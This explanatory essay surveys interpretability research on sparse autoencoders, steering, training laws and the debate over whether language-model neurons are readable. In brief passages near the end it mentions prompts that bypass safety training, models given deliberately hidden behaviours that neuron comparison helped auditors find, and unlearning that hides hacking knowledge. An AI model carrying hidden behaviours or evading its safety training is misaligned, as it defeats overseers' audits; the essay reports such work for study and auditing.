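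*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves with a two-dimensional example that two reconstructions with the same error and the same number of active features can preserve different information. For instance, one might keep a date and blur a place, while the other does the reverse. A feature list therefore describes a layer incompletely, and the usual scores don't show which behaviours depend on the missing part.

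### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A motif is surprising only in comparison with a randomised network, and the same is true of a feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which marked words activated that feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

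This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random weights turn it into another consistent list, and an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers instead, the descriptions did little better than chance.

Another measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as abstract features should, while those in the random models still responded to only one word or a few. The comparison with an untrained null model therefore doesn't discredit every feature, but it does show that an easily described feature may not be a result of training. The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence,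 since a random network has no correct answer to change.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether single features correspond to known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

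They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four leading autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variation. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, which keeps the same number of entries active for every input, found 43%. It found 99.9% when all the features were equally common. Autoencoders can recover the true features under favourable conditions, but nobody studying a language model has a list of the true features to check against.

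### Are features the model's real parts?

There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions. Some hopes for AI safety depend on the much stronger claim that a model computes only with such directions and that each has one simple meaning. If so, a complete list of the directions would fully describe the model, and people could search that list for anything dangerous.

But the catalogue has no natural size. Suppose a model represents dates with 12 features for months and 31 for days, so each date activates two of them. A large dictionary can have a separate entry for each of the 366 dates, and a sparse autoencoder will tend to learn this dictionary because each date then needs only one active entry. Its entries don't show that the model combines a month and a day. Gao and colleagues point out in their work on GPT-4 that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything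 perfectly with one active entry at a time and have no structure.

Some of a model's variables may also mean nothing outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who labels features by reading the texts that activate them could easily miss a variable like this. Other variables may stand for concepts that the person studying the model doesn't know. A direction that represents entropy would rise both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who hadn't studied thermodynamics, even though it has a single meaning.

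A single direction may not be enough to represent some information. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in two language models. A position on a circle takes two numbers, and neither is very informative without the other.

A system can even pursue something that none of its parts represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. *E. coli* moves towards food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving, and nothing in the cell stands for the food's direction. Similarly, a chess program that searches millions of positions may prefer a move for reasons recorded only in the search as a whole. A complete list of the program's parts could therefore leave out its plan.

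These objections matter more for some uses than for others. Researchers who found a feature that reliably caused deception would learn something important, even if their catalogue was very incomplete. But finding no such feature in it would not show that the model never deceives.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Researchers can also start with a simple model of how a network does a task and test whether the network follows it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory of this approach and illustrates it with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious simple model has two internal variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if the two variables are equal.

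A network simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand shows how the test works. Let a triangle be 1, a square 2 and a pentagon 3, and call the four shapes a, b, c and d. The network computes

p = |a − b|, q = |c − d|, s = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q),

and answers "no" if s is above zero and "yes" otherwise. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, p is 0 and q is 1. That makes s equal to 0.1, so the network correctly answers "no".

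We can then run the network on another input that begins with a triangle and a square, where p is 1, and copy that value of p into the first calculation. With p and q both 1, s is −1.8 and the answer becomes "yes". The simple model predicts this, because neither pair now counts as matching. "Yes" is the wrong answer for the shapes in the first input, so we couldn't have predicted it just from knowing that the network does the task correctly.

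This swap is called an interchange intervention. The network's score is the share of swaps after which its output matches the simple model's. This scoring applies the test for coarse-graining to interventions.

In a trained network, p is probably spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a map that turns the layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an algorithm can fit because of the map rather than the network. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

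The researchers also tested language models with random weights, which could not work out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. With a flexible enough map, these models still matched a simple algorithm on 100% of swaps, including swaps not used to train the map.

Maps that only rotate the coordinates are much harder to abuse. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only after the model had learned the task. But allowing only rotations assumes that the model stores information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough as training went on. A high score is therefore stronger evidence if the map is simple and fails on an untrained copy of the model.

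Several algorithms can also pass the test on the same network. Causal abstraction still comes closer to a closed description than a list of features does, because it includes a rule for how the variables produce the answer, though the rule covers only the task the researcher chose.

### Steering

Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, requires no theory of how a task works. In a common version, researchers record a layer's activity on texts that show some trait, such as flattery, and on texts that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

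v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Researchers detect the trait in a new text by measuring how far the activity h extends along v. They steer the model by replacing h with h + cv, where c sets the strength of the change. *Interpretability through two lenses* mentions "persona vectors", which nudge a model towards a personality trait, and models that engineers have made talk like pirates.

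The method predicts that pushing activity along v will make the trait more common, which is useful for controlling a model. It doesn't explain what earlier computation set the activity along v, or how later layers turn that activity into words. It also doesn't guarantee that v represents only the trait. If the flattering examples were also longer, v would partly represent length, and steering would produce longer replies.

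Even when a trait can be read from a direction, the model may not use that direction to produce the trait, just as some of the 6502's transistors tracked a pixel's brightness without helping to set it. Successful steering rules this out, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction is one of the model's natural units. When Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoder features to make targeted edits to a model's output, partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

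A steering direction is therefore a label that people can also use as a control. It isn't a closed description, because the current activity along v isn't enough to predict the activity along v at the next token.

### Laws of training

Some quantities do follow laws that ignore almost all the detail. The best known are scaling laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that for models of the same general design, the final prediction error depends predictably on the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. If size is the limiting factor, the error L of a model with N parameters follows

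L = kN^(−a),

where k and a are constants. Suppose a is 0.1. A model ten times larger then has an error 21% lower, and halving the error takes a model 1,024 times larger. Engineers use such curves to decide how to spend a training budget. The estimate that GPT-4's reconstruction was worth 10% of its training also needs a curve of this kind, to convert an error into an amount of computation.

Like the growth laws, scaling laws need very few variables, but researchers understand them less well. One constant in the growth laws is the speed of the ribosomes, but nobody can reliably calculate a from the training text and the model's design. Researchers therefore can't use the law to predict how a would change with a different kind of text, or when the curve will bend. The law also predicts only an average, and two models with the same average error could differ in how often they lie.

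Theorists have a better explanation for a law about the steepness of the error. Picture the error as a valley with the shape ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. Each training step moves the weights downhill by the slope times a learning rate η, which changes x to

(1 − ηh)x.

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers train networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about this limit and then stays there, because as the weights swing from side to side across a steep valley, they also drift towards places where it is less steep. Like the feedback that controls *E. coli*'s tumbling rate, this feedback holds one quantity near a set level whatever the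 other details are.

Another law concerns the last hidden layer of an image classifier. By the end of training, images of the same class produce nearly the same activity, and the averages for the different classes lie as far apart as geometry allows. With ten classes, the directions from their centre to any two averages are about 96 degrees apart. The law describes the inside of the network precisely, but it is the same whatever the classes are, so it can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

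Unlike feature lists, these laws need none of the discarded detail. But they seldom predict the quantities that people want explained.

### Stiff and loose directions

The largest curvature also measures how strongly the error responds to the combination of weights that affects it most. If a few combinations affect the error strongly and most barely affect it, the network is sloppy in the same sense as many models of cells.

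A network with two weights shows how this can arise. Suppose its output is w₁w₂x and the correct output is x. Then any two weights whose product is 1 give the correct output. If both weights are 1 and the error is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the two eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Raising both weights slightly increases the error, but raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes it.

Training with very small steps never changes w₁² − w₂². Weights that start at 2 and 0.1 therefore end at about 2.06 and 0.49, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two trained networks behave identically. The task fixes the stiff combination, while the loose one depends on where training began. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in larger networks. Conservation of material limits what a cell can do, but the conserved quantity in this example does not affect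 the trained network's behaviour.

Some evidence points to the same pattern in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues cite studies of classifiers that link the few unusually large eigenvalues to the classes the network has to tell apart. *Interpretability through two lenses* cites 2024 research finding that many deep networks move through the same low-dimensional space as they train.

In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) looked for a few neurons that could represent a whole layer. In one experiment, a network with ten hidden neurons learned to copy a network with two. They recorded each neuron's activity as on or off, then searched, without using the correct answers, for the subset that best preserved the statistics of the full record. The method recovered a minimal set of neurons matching those in the two-neuron network. On handwritten digits,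 the chosen neurons also performed better than random subsets of the same size. These networks are very small, and the method doesn't explain what the chosen neurons do.

Sloppiness has so far done little to explain particular behaviours. Wang and colleagues perhaps came closest when they made small random changes to a model's weights and found a mechanism for counting spaces. The loose directions made the experiment possible, but the explanation came from seeing which tokens the changes affected.

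Stiff directions are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. A weight that matters for only one prompt in a million adds about a millionth of what it would add to the average curvature if it mattered just as much for every prompt. It would count as loose even if that prompt were the only one on which the model did something dangerous.

### A physics and a biology of models

Simon and colleagues argue that the laws of training are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. Their other evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and similar internal representations in networks with different designs. They also cite the use of theory to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, which lets engineers find a good setting on a small model and use it on a large one.

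Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think each field needs the other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that only a few features matter at a time and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why a mechanism forms, as Muşat and colleagues did for induction heads in a simplified transformer. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they list a formal definition of a feature among the open problems.

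*Interpretability through two lenses* argues more strongly for a physics approach. It objects that the biological approach adds complexity by producing millions of features that can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. It calls instead for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

One reader replied that a single large-scale variable would miss the failures that matter most for safety. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, an average over millions of parameters won't reveal that weakness. The reader also suggested judging a variable by whether people can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort. By that standard, a crude steering direction could be more useful than an exact law about the average error.

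## What happens to explanations as models grow

If size is what makes networks hard to explain, explanations should get worse as models grow. Other accounts of the difficulty predict different trends.

| Main obstacle | What should happen as models grow |
|---|---|
| The number of parts | The same effort explains a smaller share of the model, and automation restores the share |
| Dense interaction between parts | Descriptions of single parts stay good, but whole behaviours stay unexplained |
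| Badly chosen variables | A better unit or a better tool helps at every size |
| Too little room, so that parts have to share jobs | Models become easier to read, because each part can specialise |

If a team explains more of a model than another team did three years earlier, the reason may be cheaper labour, better tools, a better-designed model, or some combination. The most informative comparisons change one of these factors and hold the others constant.

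### Chinchilla by hand

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied methods from work on small models to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter (A, B, C or D). The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter only 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so they couldn't have studied this ability in the smaller model.

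They calculated how much each attention head and each layer of neurons directly raised the score of the right letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 layers of neurons, but 32 heads and 13 layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of those 45 parts with their outputs from another question. The model mostly switched to the letter that was right for the other question.

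The most interesting of the 45 were heads that find the letter of the right answer and copy it into the prediction. Each of these heads matches a signal from earlier in the model, such as "the second option", with one of the four labels. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the information used in this match to three numbers without hurting performance, and they described the heads in a few lines of code.

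If those three numbers stand for "first item", "second item" and so on, the description should work for any labels. Neither changing the punctuation between the options nor deleting the prompt's introduction made a significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself did badly on that version.

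Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the study as evidence that this kind of work won't scale, since it took months and the explanation weakened when the format changed slightly. The months of work are at least partly a problem of size, and Lieberum and colleagues themselves call for more automation. The weak explanation is a different problem, one the researchers could have had in a model a thousandth of the size. They found the right 45 parts of a very large model fairly smoothly, but had trouble saying what three numbers in a single head meant.

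### The same circuit at different sizes

The labour would matter less if explanations of small models also held for large ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points in training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

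In the 160-million-parameter model, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this information to steer a third group away from "John", and the third group copies the other name. The larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, mainly use the same three steps, though they also use a type of head that the smaller model lacks. Individual heads changed function during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. For example, one head in the 160-million-parameter model started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of text and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over.

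Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. But extra parts needn't make an explanation much longer. If a smaller model has three heads that copy names and a larger one has six, the same sentence can describe them in both models.

For these tasks, then, the number of parts was not much of an obstacle. But Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms. For Chinchilla's ability to pick the right letter, no small model was available to learn from. Developers build large models mainly for abilities like that.

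### The neuron for cats and cars

Some of interpretability's best results, including the curve detectors, came from InceptionV1's early layers, but the network's last layers seemed hopeless to interpret. One late neuron became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another well-known case, a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Many researchers took these as signs of superposition, a hypothesis that then shaped much larger projects. According to Anthropic's research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition was one of two hypotheses behind the company's general approach to finding features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

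In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who first presented this evidence, withdrew it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and his colleagues misread both cases, and that people can study most neurons without first untangling them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up technical study of one language model, but the essay's best evidence comes from images.

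高 (2026) explains the new reading of the two cases in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, published by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera, with its two sides symmetrical. Later layers use that information for both dogs and cars.

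The original mistake came partly from the program used to generate the image that most activated a neuron. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Goodfire's newer version generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do. The researchers also look at what most suppresses a neuron, which the old method left out.

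This is a clear case of badly chosen variables. The neuron seemed to combine two unrelated things because "cat or car" described it with nouns, when its function was geometric. Explaining it did not require a smaller network.

### Same size, different design

Cammarata also reports a nearly ideal experiment. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With design changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the model size and training data were the same. This shouldn't have happened if the number of neurons had been the obstacle.

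The tools improved along with the design, which weakens the comparison. Cammarata says the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so better tools can't account for the whole change. Another weakness is that a researcher with a hypothesis is not the best judge of what counts as easy to interpret.

He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Small versions had coarser categories, so one neuron might cover cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Growth therefore separates jobs in these networks, as predicted in the last row of the table, but it isn't what makes them readable, because the small versions were readable too.

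高 describes a more extreme test, in which a layer of InceptionV1 was cut from 480 neurons to 10 and the network was retrained from scratch. All signals had to pass through this layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network this short of neurons should represent unrelated features in the same neurons. But all ten neurons were interpretable, and each responded to a broader range of related features than the original neurons did. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

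This seems to contradict the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which arranged five features as a pentagon when it had room for only two. But the toy's features were independent by construction, so it couldn't merge them into a broader category, as a network can with curves at different angles. A network can save space by generalising across related features and by overlapping unrelated ones, and real data contain both kinds. It can also drop features, as the toy did when all five were always active. A squeezed layer could therefore be easy to read partly because the network has stopped detecting much of what it used to detect.

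### Nine-tenths of a language model's neurons

The neurons in current language models are slightly more complicated than the kind described at the start. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate g and the up value u, and multiplies them after bending the first:

a = s(g) × u, where s(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)).

When g is large, s(g) is almost equal to g, and when g is very negative, s(g) is almost zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by a and adds the result to the running total that later layers take as input. Because u can be positive or negative, a can be too, and when a is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. Each neuron therefore has two poles, one for each sign of a, which may have different functions.

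In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the loosest measure. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

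The models, the tools and the measure all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise doesn't measure progress in any one of them. But it counts against the idea that single neurons become unreadable in big models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If that holds up, neurons in one of the largest models are easier to describe than researchers in 2023 thought neurons in a one-layer model were.

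He acknowledges that the 90% is imprecise, partly because it depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses the auditor counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An auditor would count one job from the strong responses alone, but might count three from all of them. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. He says early reviewers felt lost without a number, but that it should serve only as a rough guide.

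### How a neuron might branch

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new inputs step by step, each extending an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was polysemantic.

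If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network might pair "iy" in a neuron with almost anything that seldom occurs alongside it, so researchers learn nothing about either from the pairing. If recursive generalization is right instead, there is a reason for each of the neuron's responses, and a researcher who knows one has some idea where to look for the next.

The risk is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron whose responses start with yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and end with broccoli. A clever reader could make up a similar story for two inputs picked at random. As with motifs, the claim needs a null model, here how often people find a convincing chain between responses of different neurons.

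Watching the chain form during training is better evidence than reconstructing it afterwards. If the hypothesis is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" earlier in training than it responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata has followed neurons over training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, even in the least readable neurons of the original InceptionV1. This is one researcher's report, and he chose which neurons to follow.

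### What the descriptions predict

In the companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues quantified some of these claims using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

Small rises in error can undo much of a model's training, as Bushnaq (2024) pointed out about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. By the scaling law given earlier, a model with 2.9% more error is roughly equivalent to one with 25% fewer parameters if the exponent is 0.1, or 44% fewer if it is 0.05. This is a real loss, but much smaller than sparse autoencoders have caused.

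The average also doesn't show which tokens are affected. Suppose the normal error is 2, so the rise is 0.058. If that rise came entirely from one token in a hundred, the error on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the right word about 330 times less likely. Removing weak activations could therefore leave ordinary text almost unaffected and still destroy the model's ability to handle something rare.

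Tigges, Kowal and colleagues next asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier parts drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. A neuron that plays different roles in different contexts should show up as several groups, so the method directly addresses context dependence. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

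Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions in three tests.

In the first, the model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from passages about cooking and tax law, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. High accuracy can also be of little use if a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of a million passages, the model would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag almost 50,000.

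In the second test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This is a tougher test, because the simulation has to get the strength right at each token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo. If switching off a neuron raised the error by 0.010, and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the simulated activations would lower it by 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The 73% figure also covers only the neuron's strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

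The third test is the most impressive. The model used the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only listed known examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

The results may also depend on the text the models were given. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, on puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt, and on prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Cases like the last are the main reason people want interpretability. The same post suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than the prompt does. Learning that a Colorado neuron is active in a text about Colorado doesn't meet that standard.

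### More neurons for every token

The 92.2% figure came from one model, so it can't show a trend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 open models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model has to keep at each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family of dense models (those without experts).

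| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

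These results give both sides some support. The number of neurons that matter at one token grows more slowly than the model, which fits the idea that neurons specialise as models grow. But the number still grows, so a description of all of them gets longer. At 20 words per neuron, it would be 280,000 words long for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5.7 million for the largest. The reader from the earlier example would need more than two months to read the explanation of a single token's prediction in the largest model.

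The number of pairs grows even faster. The 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs and the 286,000 form about 41 billion, over 400 times as many, in a model 100 times larger. Most of those pairs may not matter, though. If the number of strong partners per neuron stays the same, the work grows only 20-fold. The count of active neurons shows that more neurons could interact at each token, but not whether each has more strong partners.

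Part of the increase may come from how it is measured. Larger models make smaller errors, so a 2.9% rise in error is a smaller absolute amount for them and harder to stay within. The slope might be gentler if the limit were the same absolute rise in error for every model.

inneratom-ai also looked more closely at Goodfire's number. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and the companion study left it whole. Counting that expert's neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A better way of choosing which to keep brings this down to 12%, so the model is still sparse by the same standard, but less so than the headline suggests.

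The design of such models can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends only legal text to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard program sorted the tokens into groups as when the router did. Nobody has yet run this test on Goodfire's model, where the token's identity has much less influence on the choice of expert.

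### What is left of superposition

Goodfire markets products for work on language models and in the life sciences, so it benefits if customers believe that models are readable. It has less at stake in neurons specifically, and says in a statement of its aims that it isn't attached to any individual technique. Its commercial interest makes confirmation by others more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

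Some of that confirmation came before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They then traced circuits directly from neuron to neuron. If neurons do as well as autoencoder features, researchers can avoid the reconstruction errors that made GPT-4 perform like a much weaker model.

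*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because these topics are so different, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based only on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

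In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. But it suggests that much apparent polysemanticity came from describing neurons by their inputs, and so from the choice of variables.

Superposition may also occur in only part of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that trained transformers probably use superposition in the running total between layers, but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that space is scarcer in the running total because every layer writes to it, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a result from Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a small model's weights into simple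 pieces and found fewer pieces in use than the model had neurons.

On this view, Elhage and colleagues described a real way of storing information, and later researchers looked for it in the wrong place. It would also explain why sparse autoencoders find something to separate in the running total, even if each neuron that writes to it has a clear function. The argument applies only to models that are short of capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

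### Agents as laboratory staff

A team of specialists spent months studying one of Chinchilla's abilities. Three years later, AI agents do much of this work. In Goodfire's study, agents experiment on a neuron and write its description. According to 高, they also traced and cut connections in the car-and-dog circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent choose neurons for a given purpose, using automated descriptions and the passages that activated the neurons most.

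The cost of describing neurons one by one should be manageable. Going by the shares and counts for Gemma 3, the smallest model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.3 million. If an agent could describe and check a neuron for a dollar, describing them all would cost about $37,000 for the smallest model and $1.3 million for the largest. The larger sum is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains such models, and the price of this kind of labour tends to fall. This is the result we would expect from the first row of the table if the number of parts is the obstacle.

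Even if testing one pair for an interaction cost only a hundredth of a cent, testing every pair would cost about $68,000 in the smallest model and $88 million in the largest. Researchers avoid most of that cost by tracing only the connections that matter for a particular output, but they have to start again for each new output. Agents make this tracing cheaper, but they don't make the resulting explanations shorter.

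Agents also repeat their mistakes at scale. An automated tool that Cammarata used described the *Titanic* neuron as having unrelated functions. In fact, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. This error made the model look messier than it was. An agent that finds common themes too readily would make the model look tidier than it is, and a similar model grading the description may accept the same theme. People can check only a small sample of a million descriptions.

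### A list of neurons and a list of genes

Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to a 2026 newsroomamerica.com article on the essay. The article also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Biologists have experimental evidence about the function of about two-thirds of *E. coli*'s genes, but they wouldn't claim to understand two-thirds of what the cell does. Knowing that Crp responds to cyclic AMP and AraC to arabinose isn't enough to predict that the cell will ignore a short spell without glucose. That depends on how the two are connected, and on the rate and threshold that set the delay. Similarly,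 a complete list of labelled neurons wouldn't explain why a model flatters one user and corrects another.

Unlike biologists, researchers with such a list can read every connection between the neurons exactly. At worst, they could read the connections but there would be too many to understand. Facts are a mild example of this problem. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so no single neuron holds the fact. But these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person looking at them could probably guess the fact.

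In the second part of their work, they tested whether labelled neurons are useful for safety, which is closer to explaining behaviour. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A developer who only wants to block harmful requests therefore has little reason to label neurons first.

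Neurons were more useful for finding out what had changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had hidden behaviours that their developers had added deliberately, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

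Geneticists do something similar when they compare a mutant with a normal animal. The difference between two systems can have a short description even if neither system does, and the number of parts hardly matters as long as most of them stayed the same. But this works only if researchers have a version of the model without the behaviour, and they have none for anything the model learned in its original training.
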